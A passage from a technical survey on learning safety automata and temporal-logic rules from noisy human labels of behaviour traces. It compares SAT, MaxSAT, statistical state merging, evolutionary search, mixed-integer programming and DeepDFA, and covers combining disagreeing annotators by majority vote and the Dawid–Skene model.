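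With many wrong labels, the learned automaton almost always grows. Suppose we label 1,000 different traces over three symbols correctly according to the office rule, then flip 100 of the labels at random. There are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose the 100. A safety automaton with up to 30 live states has at most $31^{90}$ transition tables, or about $2 \times 10^{134}$, and each table assigns only one set of labels to the traces. Automata of this size can therefore fit fewer than one in 300,000 of the choices. In almost every case, either the labels contradict each other or the smallest consistent automaton has more than 30 live states, although the office rule has only two.

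That is far more than exact search could handle in the experiments on random automata, so a SAT learner would probably run out of time. State merging would still finish quickly, but it would produce an automaton that no one could read. An error rate of 10% is not extreme, since about 11% of people's judgements in *Little Tricky Logic* were wrong.

### State merging with flipped labels

One of the best-known tests of learning from wrong labels was a 2004 contest at GECCO, a conference on genetic and evolutionary computation. According to Ulyantsev and colleagues, contestants had to recover a target DFA after 10% of the training labels were randomly flipped. Lucas (2004) announced Jonatan Gomez as the winner in *GECCO 2004 Competition Results*. Gomez describes an approach to learning DFAs that aims for candidates with 80% precision on the training traces. Requiring candidates to match every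 label would have excluded the target DFA itself, which matches only 90% of the labels.

*Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm* (Lucas and Reynolds, 2005) compares EDSM with an evolutionary method that mutates the transition table and gives each state the majority label of the traces that end there, so correct labels can outvote a wrong one. The evolutionary method consistently did better than EDSM on noisy data, and it also did better than other significant methods from two then-recent competitions. Ulyantsev and colleagues add that it clearly beat every entry in the GECCO contest.

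The result is consistent with the idea that a strict conflict test makes EDSM fragile, but wrong labels may not explain the whole difference. Lucas and Reynolds also found that their method did better on small, sparse samples without noise. Ulyantsev and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, EDSM was clearly better on clean data from larger, 32-state targets.

The evolutionary method also uses an estimate of the target's size, which EDSM lacks. It fixes the number of states at 1.25 times that estimate (Bongard and Lipson, 2005, *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*). This limits how many wrong labels it can fit, whereas EDSM can keep adding states. A size limit might also help with human labels of behaviour, but the owners would have to guess how many states their rule needs.

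Shayani and Bentley (2007), in *A More Bio-plausible Approach to the Evolutionary Inference of Finite State Machines*, state more strongly that noise dramatically reduces the performance of EDSM and related methods. They cite Lucas and Reynolds for this, so their statement is not independent evidence. They also point out that evolutionary methods scale badly as the target grows.

### Angluin's algorithm with wrong answers

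In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether a learner removes noise or copies it. They generated random DFAs, mostly with 20 to 60 states, and disturbed their answers to create a "noisy device". They then used a later version of Angluin's algorithm to learn an automaton by querying the device, and compared this automaton with both the device and the original DFA on random words averaging 99 symbols.

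In the simplest setting, the device reversed its answer for each word with a small probability. It stored each answer, so asking again could not correct an error. The table shows the average results for 50 DFAs:

| Words with a flipped answer | Words the learned automaton got wrong | Errors relative to the noisy device |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 12.6 times as many |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 8.8 times as many |
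| 0.25% | 0.33% | 1.3 times as many |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | about a fifth |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | about a seventeenth |

Below about 0.25% noise, the algorithm removed most of the noise. Above that, the learned automaton matched the original rule less closely than the noisy device did, and at 1% the gap was large. These thresholds apply to random DFAs of this size and to a learner that chooses its own questions, so they are not limits for human labels. But the sharp change is a reason not to assume that 1% wrong labels will produce a rule that is 1% wrong.

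The algorithm's stopping test helps explain the errors. Ye and colleagues compare the automaton with the answers on many random words instead of asking directly whether it is correct. Any disagreement counts as a counterexample and leads to another state. By their formula, the test in round 40 uses about 6,700 words. If 0.1% of the answers are wrong, about seven will be wrong in that test, so even a perfect automaton would almost certainly fail. The algorithm then adds states to fit the wrong answers, and in practice it usually runs until the limit of 250 rounds.

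The automata grew accordingly. In a separate set of runs, they averaged 67 states when 0.1% of answers were flipped and 183 when 1% were. Ye and colleagues tried returning an earlier, smaller automaton if it behaved almost like the final one. This removed about a third of the states when noise was low, but almost none at 1%.

*DeepDFA* (2024) reports an even larger increase in states with 1% wrong labels. In one test with ten-state targets, a neural network learned from the labels, and L* then extracted an automaton from the network. The extracted automaton had more than ten times as many states as the target, but it was slightly more accurate than the automata learned by the paper's own method, which averaged 11.5 states. An oversized automaton can therefore classify well, but it loses much of its readability.

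Word length also affected how well the learner did. With 0.25% of answers flipped and words averaging 19 symbols, the learned automaton was closer to the original than the noisy device was. It was further away than the device when words averaged 99 or 999 symbols. Ye and colleagues suggest that very long words lead to overfitting. If this also holds for labelled recordings, long agent logs are a problem even when annotators judge them as accurately as short ones.

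The researchers also changed random symbols within the words and kept the correct verdict for each changed word. This resembles an event abstraction that sometimes records the wrong event. The algorithm again removed the noise only when it affected a small share of verdicts, below a threshold between 0.1% and 0.5%. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes the same danger for reward machines, automata that track a robot's progress through a task. Earlier methods revise the machine whenever a trace contradicts it, but when sensors are unreliable, this makes the machine overfit to their errors.

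Another of Ye and colleagues' experiments is closer to a safety rule. They chose DFAs that reject every word beginning with three *a*s, then made the device accept each of these words with probability one half, as if an annotator missed half the violations at random. The learned automaton was closer to the original than to a version that accepts all such words, but only by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. Even this modest result needs caution, because the reported average distances to the two automata add up to less than the distance between those automata, which is impossible for exact averages over the same cases.

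The results were worst when the errors were systematic, with the noisy device also accepting every word for which a running count of its symbols ended at zero or below. At every noise level, the learned automaton was further from the original than the device was, and closer to the device than to the original. Even when the device differed from the original on 0.025% of words, the learned automaton differed from it on 0.035%.

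Ye and colleagues use a proof about random flips to explain the contrast. With flip probability $p$, the probability that a randomly flipped language agrees with any fixed language on its first $n$ words is at most $\max(p, 1-p)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. There are only countably many languages whose words a program can list, so the flipped language is almost surely not one of them. Random noise therefore has no pattern for an automaton to capture, although a learner can still memorise individual errors in a finite sample.

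A human misconception can be much simpler than a counter. Ben believes the first approval covers everything after it. His labels fit a safety automaton with four states: nothing pending, pending, approved for good, and violated. A learner that trusts these labels will find no contradiction, and with enough of them it will return exactly Ben's rule. If the owners agree with Ana that every private read needs a new approval, more labels from Ben will make the learner more likely to return the wrong automaton.

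## Which methods can learn an automaton when some labels are wrong?

To tolerate wrong labels, a learner must be free to disagree with some of them, but it also needs a reason to agree with most. Many noise-tolerant methods therefore weigh the labels that an automaton contradicts against its size. For an automaton $A$ with $|A|$ states, the combined cost is

$$\text{cost}(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,[A(w_j) \neq y_j] \;+\; \lambda\,|A| .$$

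The bracket is 1 if the automaton contradicts label $j$ and 0 otherwise, $c_j$ is the penalty for contradicting that label, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each state. If every $c_j$ is 1, an extra state is worth adding only if it reduces the number of contradicted labels by more than $\lambda$. A learner can also look for the smallest automaton that contradicts at most $K$ labels, or for the automaton with at most $n$ states that contradicts the fewest.

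Counting contradicted labels makes sense if the wrong labels are random flips. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\eta < \tfrac12$, and a candidate automaton differs from the intended rule on $d$ traces in the sample. On each of these traces, the recorded label matches the intended rule with probability $1-\eta$ and the candidate with probability $\eta$. On average, the candidate therefore contradicts $(1-2\eta)\,d$ more labels than the intended rule. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $d = 20$, the average gap is 16 labels, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the candidate will almost never contradict as few labels as the intended rule. With $d = 2$, it contradicts as few or fewer 19% of the time.

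This argument works in the opposite direction when errors are persistent. On every trace where Ben and the owners disagree, his label is evidence for his own rule, and no method that only counts contradictions can correct for that.

### A limit on errors or a price on states

Fixing $K$, fixing $n$ and setting a penalty $\lambda$ can give different automata. An example is the office sample with *s*, *r* and *ras* marked safe, *rs* and *rrrrs* marked unsafe, and *rrs* wrongly marked safe. The table gives the smallest number of labels that must be ignored to fit a safety automaton of each size.

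| States | Fewest ignored labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

The intended rule has three states and fits all but one label. A learner allowed to ignore one label finds an automaton of this size, and so does a learner allowed three states. A learner that minimises the number of ignored labels plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per state never does, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The total is $2 + \lambda$ for the one-state machine that accepts everything, $1 + 3\lambda$ for the best three-state machine, and $4\lambda$ for the four-state machine. The four-state machine has the lowest total when $\lambda < 2/3$, and the one-state machine does when $\lambda > 2/3$.

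This changes if people also correctly mark *srs* and *rars* unsafe. The machine that accepts everything then contradicts four labels, while the best three-state machine still contradicts one and the best four-state machine none. The three-state machine is now optimal for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 1.5. With so few labels, it seems safer to compute and compare the best automaton of each size than to rely on one value of $\lambda$.

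Rare violations cause a different problem. In an earlier example, annotators marked 59 of 1,000 recordings unsafe. A learner allowed to ignore 6% of the labels can ignore all 59 and return the machine that accepts everything. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) had this problem in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* when they learned temporal logic formulas from samples with few traces of one class. They gave each class half of the total weight, so a formula that accepts everything always misclassifies examples carrying half the weight.

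For the 1,000 recordings, these weights would make the penalty for ignoring an "unsafe" label about 16 times the penalty for ignoring a "safe" one. This keeps the learner from overlooking violations altogether, but it gives the most influence to the "unsafe" labels, which were less reliable in that example. $c_j$ can also differ by annotator.

### SAT search with at most K flipped labels

Ulyantsev and colleagues adapted the SAT encoding to find an automaton that contradicts at most $K$ labels. They add a variable $f_v$ for every labelled node $v$ of the prefix tree, which is true if the solver may ignore the label. The clauses that tie a label to the verdict of its state now apply only when $f_v$ is false:

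$$\neg f_v \Rightarrow (x_{v,i} \Rightarrow z_i) \ \text{ if } v \text{ is marked safe}, \qquad \neg f_v \Rightarrow (x_{v,i} \Rightarrow \neg z_i) \ \text{ if } v \text{ is marked unsafe}.$$

The clauses about colours and transitions stay the same. To enforce the limit, the formula contains a list of $K$ nodes, and $f_v$ is true exactly when $v$ is on the list. The nodes have to appear in increasing order, because otherwise the solver would treat every rearrangement of the same $K$ labels as a new case. Handling the noise takes a number of clauses proportional to $n + K$ times the number of labels.

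The consistency graph, which connects nodes that cannot share a state, is no longer usable when labels may be wrong. In the office sample, the root and *r* conflict because *s* is safe and *rs* is unsafe. If either label is wrong, the two nodes may belong in the same state. Without these conflicts, a clique can no longer provide a lower bound on the number of states or fix some of the colours in advance. Breadth-first numbering still works because it depends only on the transitions.

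To learn a safety automaton this way, we would add the safety clauses from earlier. Contradictory labels, such as *rs* unsafe and *rsa* safe, would no longer make the formula unsatisfiable, because the solver can ignore one of them. If two people label the same trace differently, each label needs its own $f$ variable.

Copying "safe" labels to all prefixes beforehand, as state merging required, would also be a mistake. In the earlier example of a 100-event recording wrongly marked safe, one labelling error would use up 96 of the $K$ permitted flips. The safety clauses already imply the labels of the prefixes, so only labels that people gave need an $f$ variable.

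The user has to choose $K$, and the expected number of errors is a poor choice. With 250 labels and an error rate of 1%, 2.5 errors are expected. Setting $K = 2$ would exclude the intended automaton whenever the sample contained three or more errors, which would happen 46% of the time. Setting $K = 5$ would exclude it only 4% of the time, but would let the solver ignore more correct labels. Ulyantsev and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by flipping a known percentage of the labels.

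They tested how long it takes to prove that no automaton of a given size fits. Each sample came from a random automaton over two symbols, with one more state than the solver could use, and contained 50 strings for each state the solver could use. The table shows mean times in seconds, with a limit of 30 minutes.

| States allowed | Labels flipped | With breadth-first numbering | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
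| 5 | 1% | 11.6 | 257.1 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.4 | 1,296.7 |
| 6 | 1% | 110.1 | timeout |
| 6 | 2% | 581.7 | timeout |
| 7 | 1% | 995.3 | timeout |
| 7 | 2% | timeout | timeout |

There are about 7.8 billion ways to choose five wrong labels out of 250, so to finish in 46 seconds with five states and 2% noise, the solver must rule out large numbers of them at once. But at 1% noise, each additional state multiplies the time by about nine. On clean labels, the solver handled 20 states in 15 minutes with the same numbering. Proofs of this kind guarantee that an automaton is minimal, so with noisy labels that guarantee is available only for small rules. The office rule has three states, which is well within that range.

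SAT compared less well when an automaton of the right size existed. In tests with 5 to 10 states and 1–4% noise, it was faster than the evolutionary method of Lucas and Reynolds only when there were fewer than seven states, little noise and a small sample, and then only slightly. The evolutionary method was clearly better in preliminary tests above 4% noise, so Ulyantsev and colleagues left those levels out of the main experiment. They also kept only the problems solved within the time limit, so the results don't show how often each method failed. The 11% error rate in *Little Tricky Logic* is well above the range in which SAT was competitive.

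### MaxSAT and the fewest ignored observations

With a MaxSAT solver, we do not need to choose $K$. The solver must satisfy every hard clause, and it maximises the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. For labelled traces, we can keep all the clauses about states and transitions hard and add the soft clause $\neg f_v$ with weight $c_v$ for every label. For a given number of states, the solver then finds the automaton whose ignored labels have the lowest total weight, and the list with $K$ places is no longer needed. Ulyantsev and colleagues named this translation as future work. Running the solver for one state, two states and so on would produce the kind of table shown above for the office sample.

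PMSAT-Inference, from *It's Not a Feature, It's a Bug* (2024), applies partial MaxSAT, in which some clauses must be satisfied and others may be violated, to execution traces of real systems. It ignores the fewest presumably faulty observations needed to make a deterministic automaton possible. Wallner, Aichernig and Burghard tested it on three industrial cases, among other data, and report that it inferred the correct model for each. These cases are useful because most other evidence about noise-tolerant learning comes from random automata.

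But the noise they considered came from lost messages and environmental factors. It affected the record of what a system did, whereas a wrong human label is a wrong verdict on a record that may be accurate. Both kinds of error can produce the same training data. For example, if the office log loses the approval in *ras*, the trace becomes *rs*, and a correct "safe" verdict now looks like a mistake. A learner that can ignore the label will handle both errors, but they need different remedies, because asking the annotator again does not repair the log.

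In *Active Automata Learning with Noisy Data*, Wallner, Aichernig and colleagues (2026) present an active version, Active Partial Max-SAT Learning (APMSL), in which the learner can request further observations. The software, published as *Active Automata Learning from Noisy Data* (2026), also includes a framework that turns passive learning algorithms into active ones. A machine can answer many requests for observations automatically, but with human labels, somebody would have to make another judgement for each request.

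#### Temporal formulas

Gaglione and colleagues use MaxSAT to learn formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences. Given a tolerance $\kappa$, their algorithm finds the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the traces. The structure of the formula and the rules for evaluating it are hard constraints, and each label is a soft one. It tries formulas of size 1, 2, 3 and so on until the solver finds one that satisfies enough of the label weight. It always terminates, because a large enough formula can fit any sample that has no contradictory labels.

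The tests used 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 short traces, with up to 5% of the labels in each sample reversed. An exact SAT learner exceeded the 15-minute limit on 124 samples. The MaxSAT learner exceeded it on 87 with a tolerance of 5%, and on 40 with a tolerance of 10%. A higher tolerance saved time because the search could stop at smaller formulas, but those formulas may leave out part of the rule. On the samples without noise, a 10% tolerance reduced the average formula size from 3.76 to 2.59. Any formula smaller than the smallest perfect one must contradict some labels, and in these samples all the labels were correct.

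Learning temporal logic formulas instead of automata rules out one kind of error, because temporal logic cannot express whether an event has happened an odd or even number of times. The wrong label on *rrs* produced automata in which every second private read cancels the one before it. A learner of temporal formulas could not return that rule, although it might return another wrong one.

### Merging with a statistical test

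State merging can tolerate wrong labels if a single conflict no longer blocks a merge. Sebban and Janodet proposed this in 2003 with RPNI\*, a variant of RPNI. RPNI\* gives each state the majority label of the traces that end there, and compares the proportion of misclassified training traces before and after each candidate merge. It rejects the merge only if the proportion rises significantly. It considers merges in the same order as RPNI.

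Von Berg and Aichernig include a related test as an example in AALpy. The user supplies an estimated error rate $\eta$. For a candidate merge, the program works out all the forced merges, takes the most frequent observation in each merged state as correct, and counts the observations that differ from it. If $k$ out of $N$ observations differ, it calculates

$$p = \Pr[X \geq k], \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \eta),$$

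which is the probability of at least that many mismatches if errors alone caused them. The program rejects the merge if $p$ falls below a threshold, for example 5%. Otherwise $p$ becomes the score, so merges with fewer surprising mismatches come first. At the end, the program deletes the minority observations, which leaves a deterministic automaton.

The table shows how often this test and the strict one each accept a merge. We assume that 10% of labels are wrong and that the user knows this. We also assume that a merge compares separate pairs of labels, and that in a wrong merge the two correct labels would differ half of the time.

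| Merge | Strict test | Binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10 pairs | 14% | 98% |
| Wrong, 10 pairs | 0.1% | 38% |
| Correct, 40 pairs | 0.04% | 99% |
| Wrong, 40 pairs | practically never | 2% |

The binomial test almost never blocks a correct merge, but with ten pairs it accepts more than a third of the wrong ones. Forty pairs are enough to fix that. The strict test becomes more likely to block a correct merge as the number of labels grows.

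Labels of behaviour are harder to learn from because violations are rare. If 95% of traces are truly safe and 10% of labels are flipped, the labels disagree in 18% of pairs for a correct merge and 24% for a wrong merge of unrelated traces. Reliably telling these rates apart takes hundreds of pairs per merge. The test also assumes the same error rate everywhere, so a merge can look much better than it is if annotators miss violations more often than they mark safe traces as violations.

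Von Berg and Aichernig demonstrated the test once, on a simulated car alarm with a fault. When the car is locked but a door is open, the alarm has a 10% chance of failing to notice the door closing. They generated 200 traces of 10 to 20 random actions, assumed an error rate of 1% and used the 5% threshold. The algorithm returned the correct, fault-free model, even though the errors were concentrated in one situation instead of spread evenly.

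This is encouraging, but it is one run on one small system, and the noise was again in the behaviour. The learner saw the output after every action, which corresponds to having a label on every prefix. On the same data, several algorithms that modelled the fault as part of the system each made at least one mistake, but their task was harder because they also had to learn when the fault occurs.

The binomial test and its guarantees depend on the user's estimate of $\eta$. If the estimate is too low, the test blocks correct merges and the automaton grows. If it is too high, the test accepts wrong merges and treats real distinctions as labelling mistakes. The active learner CAPAL by Chen and colleagues estimates $\eta$ from additional queries, but it needs someone to supply valid counterexamples.

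### Evolutionary search with majority labels

The evolutionary method of Lucas and Reynolds divides the problem in two. A hill climber changes the transition table at random and keeps changes that improve the fit, starting again from several random tables. For each table, the program sends all training traces through the automaton and labels every state with the majority verdict of the traces that end there. If $s_q$ safe and $u_q$ unsafe labels end in state $q$, the number of ignored labels is

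$$\sum_q \min(s_q, u_q) .$$

No other assignment of labels to states can do better for that transition table, so the search never has to guess which states accept.

In the office sample with the wrong label on *rrs*, the intended transition table sends *rs*, *rrs* and *rrrrs* to the same state. Two of those strings are labelled unsafe and one is labelled safe, so a majority vote labels the state correctly.

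Majority labelling needs a change for safety automata because it may label a state unsafe and one of its successors safe. In a safety automaton, no transition may leave the set of rejecting states. A standard minimum-cut algorithm can quickly find the set that meets this condition and contradicts the fewest labels, and the program can then merge that set into one violated state. Lucas and Reynolds did not need this step because they worked with ordinary DFAs.

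Evolutionary search cannot prove anything about the automata it has not found. When it fails to reach an acceptable fit, the cause may be too few states, more noise than expected, or bad luck in the search.

### Mixed-integer programming

Shvo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, learn automata with mixed-integer linear programming. This method minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Like the SAT encoding, it assigns the nodes of the prefix tree to states. The clause that determines a transition, for example, corresponds to the inequality

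$$x_{p(v),i} + x_{v,j} - 1 \;\leq\; y_{e(v),i,j} ,$$

where every variable is 0 or 1. A further variable for each training trace records whether the automaton misclassifies it, and the sum of these variables becomes part of the objective.

Shvo and colleagues limit the number of states in advance and penalise each transition that leads to a different state. This favours automata in which most events leave the state unchanged, and it can also rank automata with the same number of states. In the office sample with the wrong label on *rrs*, ignoring the label on either *rrs* or *rrrrs* allows a three-state automaton. The intended rule ignores the label on *rrs* and has three transitions between different states. Any rule that ignores the label on *rrrrs* needs at least four, because the second read has to lead back to clear.

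If we add the safety constraints, allow at most three states and make the penalty for each transition less than a third of the penalty for contradicting a label, the intended rule is the only optimum. Above a third, the machine that accepts everything has a lower total penalty. Small transition penalties work here because most events in the office leave the rule's state unchanged. They would help less with a rule that has to track every event.

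In experiments on goal recognition and behaviour classification, the automata performed about as well as LSTMs, a common neural network for sequences. These tasks are closer to labelled behaviour than tests on random automata are, but such datasets usually come without a known rule or a known number of wrong labels. Good accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence that the method can recover an intended rule from noisy labels. A solver that finishes proves its automaton is optimal, as with MaxSAT, and if it runs out of time it can often still return the best automaton it has found.

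### Gradient descent with DeepDFA

The methods so far search among discrete automata. *DeepDFA*, by Umili and Capobianco, instead starts with a probabilistic automaton that can be in several states at once, each with some probability, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. Each symbol $e$ has a matrix $T_e$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. If the row vector $h_t$ holds the probability of each state after $t$ symbols, reading the next symbol gives

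$$h_{t+1} = h_t\, T_{e_{t+1}}, \qquad \Pr[\text{accept}] = h_T\, v ,$$

where $v$ holds the probability that each state accepts. Training reduces the difference between these acceptance probabilities and the labels, measured by cross-entropy.

To end with an ordinary automaton, the program pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. It calculates each row of $T_e$ by dividing a set of numbers by a temperature $\tau$ and then applying a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between these probabilities. Training starts at $\tau = 1$ and multiplies the temperature by 0.999 after each pass through the data, so it falls only to about 0.82 after 200 passes, the maximum in the experiments. Umili and Capobianco found that at around 0.8 the probabilistic automaton and its rounded version had the same accuracy. A standard algorithm then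 merges equivalent states in the rounded version.

In this method, a wrong label contributes only one term to a sum over the whole sample, so it pulls the probabilities in the wrong direction but doesn't exclude any automaton. The method does not explicitly penalise the number of states. The user sets a maximum, and training tends to leave most of the surplus states unused. The maximum has to be well above the number of states in the target. For one random target with 20 states, the best results required a maximum of at least 70. Gradient descent's tendency to settle on so few states has been observed empirically but not proved.

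Umili and Capobianco first tested DeepDFA on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark over two symbols whose automata have between two and five states. With 1% of the training labels flipped, DeepDFA classified all the test strings correctly and found the right number of states for every language. The exact SAT learner returned 12 states for the two-state language and 10 for the three-state Tomita 2, with accuracies of 95% and 94%, and ran out of memory on the other five. The comparison is a little unfair because the SAT learner had to match every label, whereas the version with $K$ flips would not have had to.

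DeepDFA was tested on a language whose automaton has four states, with the label error rate raised in steps to 50%. It kept perfect accuracy and about the right number of states up to 15% error. However, the test covered only this one very small automaton, with five runs per noise level, and the errors were random flips.

The experiments also used random automata with 10, 20 and 30 states over two or three symbols. Without noise, DeepDFA took about a minute to train on the smaller targets and 14 to 16 minutes on those with 30 states, where the SAT learner ran out of memory. With 1% wrong labels, the SAT learner found no automaton even for targets with ten states, while DeepDFA's accuracy dropped only slightly.

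Two features of these experiments would be hard to reproduce with human labels. The training sets contained nearly equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, whereas violations in real behaviour are usually rare. The researchers also flipped labels only in the training data, and they chose the model size for the Tomita results using a separate development set with correct labels. A team that relies on human annotators would need a carefully checked set of recordings to choose the model size this way.

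DeepDFA can also take uncertain events as input. If a detector assigns a 70% probability to a message in the office log being an approval, the program can give *a* a weight of 70% and distribute the rest among other symbols, so that the state probabilities reflect the uncertainty. In a test on the Tomita languages with random noise added to the symbols, this worked better than replacing each uncertain symbol with the most likely one and then using SAT.

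The method isn't limited to safety rules, but it is easy to restrict it to them by making one state reject and move only to itself, and making all other states accept. The probability of being in the rejecting state then never falls as the trace gets longer. TraCeS gets the same property by multiplying factors between 0 and 1.

### Guarantees, limits and required inputs

The methods need different information in advance, which may matter as much as accuracy when choosing between them. An owner can roughly estimate the rate of random flips by having some recordings labelled twice. To set a limit on the number of states, the owner must already know something about the rule that the labels are supposed to provide.

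| Method | Guarantee | Sizes tested | Noise tested | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT with at most $K$ flips | Smallest automaton within the limit, if the solver finishes | 5–10 states; proofs that none fits up to 7 | 1–4% flipped labels | Maximum number of wrong labels |
| MaxSAT (PMSAT-Inference) | Fewest ignored observations for the permitted size | Three industrial cases, among others | Faults in execution traces | Limit on size |
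| MaxSAT for temporal formulas | Smallest formula within the tolerance | Formulas averaging about 3 parts | Up to 5% flipped labels | Tolerated share of errors |
| Statistical merging (RPNI\*, binomial test) | None for a given finite sample | One car alarm (binomial test) | A 10% fault in one situation (binomial test) | Significance threshold; for the binomial test, also an error rate |
| Evolutionary search | Best state labels for each transition table, but not the best table | 5–10 states against SAT; fails at 32 on clean data | 10% flipped labels in the GECCO contest | Estimated number of states |
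| Mixed-integer programming | Lowest combined cost, if the solver finishes | Limited by the user | Real datasets with unknown label errors | Maximum number of states; price per transition |
| DeepDFA | None | 2–30 states | 1% flipped labels; up to 50% on one four-state language | Generous maximum number of states; clean labels for choosing it |

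## How should labels from annotators who disagree be combined?

When several people label the same trace and disagree, the learner can receive one verdict per trace, every label with a weight, or a separate sample for each person. The best choice depends on why the annotators disagree. If they all have the same rule in mind and sometimes make mistakes, their combined labels can be much more accurate than any one person's, but if they have different rules in mind, the combined labels may describe a rule that none of them holds.

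### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them are wrong, which has probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028 .$$

A majority vote among three annotators reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and a vote among five reduces it to 0.9%. Both rates are still too high for a learner that requires every label to be correct. In a sample of 100 traces, the chance that every majority is right is only 6% with three annotators and 42% with five, so voting doesn't remove the need for a method that tolerates errors.

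Voting also corrects some errors better than others. In an earlier example, 50 of 1,000 recordings contained a violation, and each annotator overlooked 20% of the violations and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe recordings. A majority of three such annotators wrongly flags only 0.1% of the safe recordings, so the share of "unsafe" labels that are wrong falls from almost a third to about 2%. But the majority still overlooks 10% of the violations.

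These figures all assume that annotators make errors independently. If the three annotators share a misunderstanding and always mislabel the same traces, their majority vote is wrong as often as each of them is, and the second and third labels don't improve accuracy. Partly shared errors are probably more common. Suppose all the annotators mislabel the same 5% of traces and make independent slips on the rest, for a total error rate of 10% each. The majority vote of three annotators is then wrong on 5.8% of traces, and adding more annotators cannot bring this below 5%.

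When annotators follow different rules, a majority vote can also produce labels that no safety automaton can match, even if each annotator applies their own rule correctly. Suppose Ana requires a new approval after every private read, Ben thinks the first approval covers everything after it, and Carla accepts an approval that arrives after the message. On *rars* (read, approval, read, message), Ana and Carla outvote Ben, so the trace is labelled unsafe. On *rarsa*, which adds a final approval, Ben and Carla outvote Ana, so the trace is labelled safe. No safety automaton can give both verdicts, because once it rejects a trace it must also reject every continuation of that trace.

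The contradiction arises because Carla's rule isn't a safety rule. If every annotator applied a safety rule without mistakes, a majority that rejected a trace would also reject all its extensions, so the majority vote would define a safety rule too.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which studies how to combine answers from several language models, proves that majority vote is optimal if the models are equally accurate and err independently. If annotators differ in reliability, the more reliable ones should count for more, but measuring reliability seems to require the correct labels, which we don't have.

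Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where the patient's true response is often unavailable. For safety labels, their model gives each annotator $j$ two error rates: $m_j$ is the probability of marking an unsafe trace safe, and $f_j$ is the probability of marking a safe trace unsafe. A further number, $\pi$, is the share of traces that are unsafe. The procedure works as follows:

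1. For each trace, take the share of annotators who marked it unsafe as a first estimate of the probability that it is unsafe.
2. Estimate $\pi$ and every annotator's error rates from these probabilities. A trace with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an unsafe trace and 0.3 of a safe one.
3. Recalculate the probability for each trace from the new error rates, using Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{unsafe} \mid \text{labels}]}{\Pr[\text{safe} \mid \text{labels}]} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_{j \text{ said unsafe}} \frac{1-m_j}{f_j} \prod_{j \text{ said safe}} \frac{m_j}{1-f_j} .$$

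4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then give each trace its more probable label.

Dawid and Skene call this method "slow but sure". *Data coding models*, a chapter of the documentation for the statistical software Stan, notes that the method extends easily to projects where not every annotator labels every item.

The probabilities also help identify traces worth reviewing. With the rates from the earlier example ($\pi = 0.05$, $m = 0.2$ and $f = 0.02$ for every annotator), a trace that two of three annotators marked unsafe has a 95% probability of being unsafe. A trace that only one of them marked unsafe has an 8% probability. A majority vote would label this second trace safe, just like a trace that nobody marked unsafe, but a careful owner would watch the recording again.

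It may seem odd that error rates can be estimated without the truth. The information is in how often people agree. Suppose Dana is wrong 10% of the time, Emil and Farah are each wrong 30% of the time, and errors are equally likely on safe and unsafe traces. Dana then agrees with Emil on 66% of traces and with Farah on 66%, but Emil and Farah agree with each other on only 58%. For independent errors, the agreement rate $a_{jk}$ between two people satisfies

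$$2a_{jk} - 1 = (1-2e_j)(1-2e_k) ,$$

where $e_j$ and $e_k$ are their error rates. The three agreement rates give $(1-2e_{\text{Dana}})^2 = 0.32 \times 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64$, so Dana's error rate is 0.1. The equation has another solution, 0.9, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three people were usually wrong. The method has to assume that they are usually right.

The more serious assumption is that annotators' errors are independent once we know the correct label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the key assumption of the model. Suppose Emil and Farah share a misconception and always give the same label, which is still wrong 30% of the time. Dana then disagrees with them on 34% of traces. The model fits these labels perfectly with an estimated error rate of zero for Emil and Farah and 34% for Dana. A persistent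 error shared by two people therefore does more damage here than in a majority vote, because it also lowers the estimated accuracy of the person who is right.

The assumption can fail for recordings of behaviour even when annotators have no misconceptions. If an action is a violation only because of a much earlier event, everyone finds it hard to spot, so several annotators are likely to miss it together. Because the model gives each annotator one rate for all unsafe traces, it will count these shared misses as evidence that the traces are safe.

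The best protection is probably a set of traces that the owners have labelled themselves. If Dana gets 5 of 50 such traces wrong, her estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on what her colleagues believe.

### Weighting labels by reliability

With error rates in hand, we can give the learner every label instead of one verdict per trace. Suppose there is one intended rule, and each annotator's errors are independent of the trace and of other labels. Let $e_i$ be the error rate of the person who gave label $i$. If automaton $A$ is the intended rule, each label that agrees with $A$ has probability $1-e_i$, and each label that contradicts it has probability $e_i$. The probability of all the labels is then

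$$\Pr[\text{labels} \mid A] = \prod_i (1-e_i) \prod_{i:\, A(w_i) \neq y_i} \frac{e_i}{1-e_i} .$$

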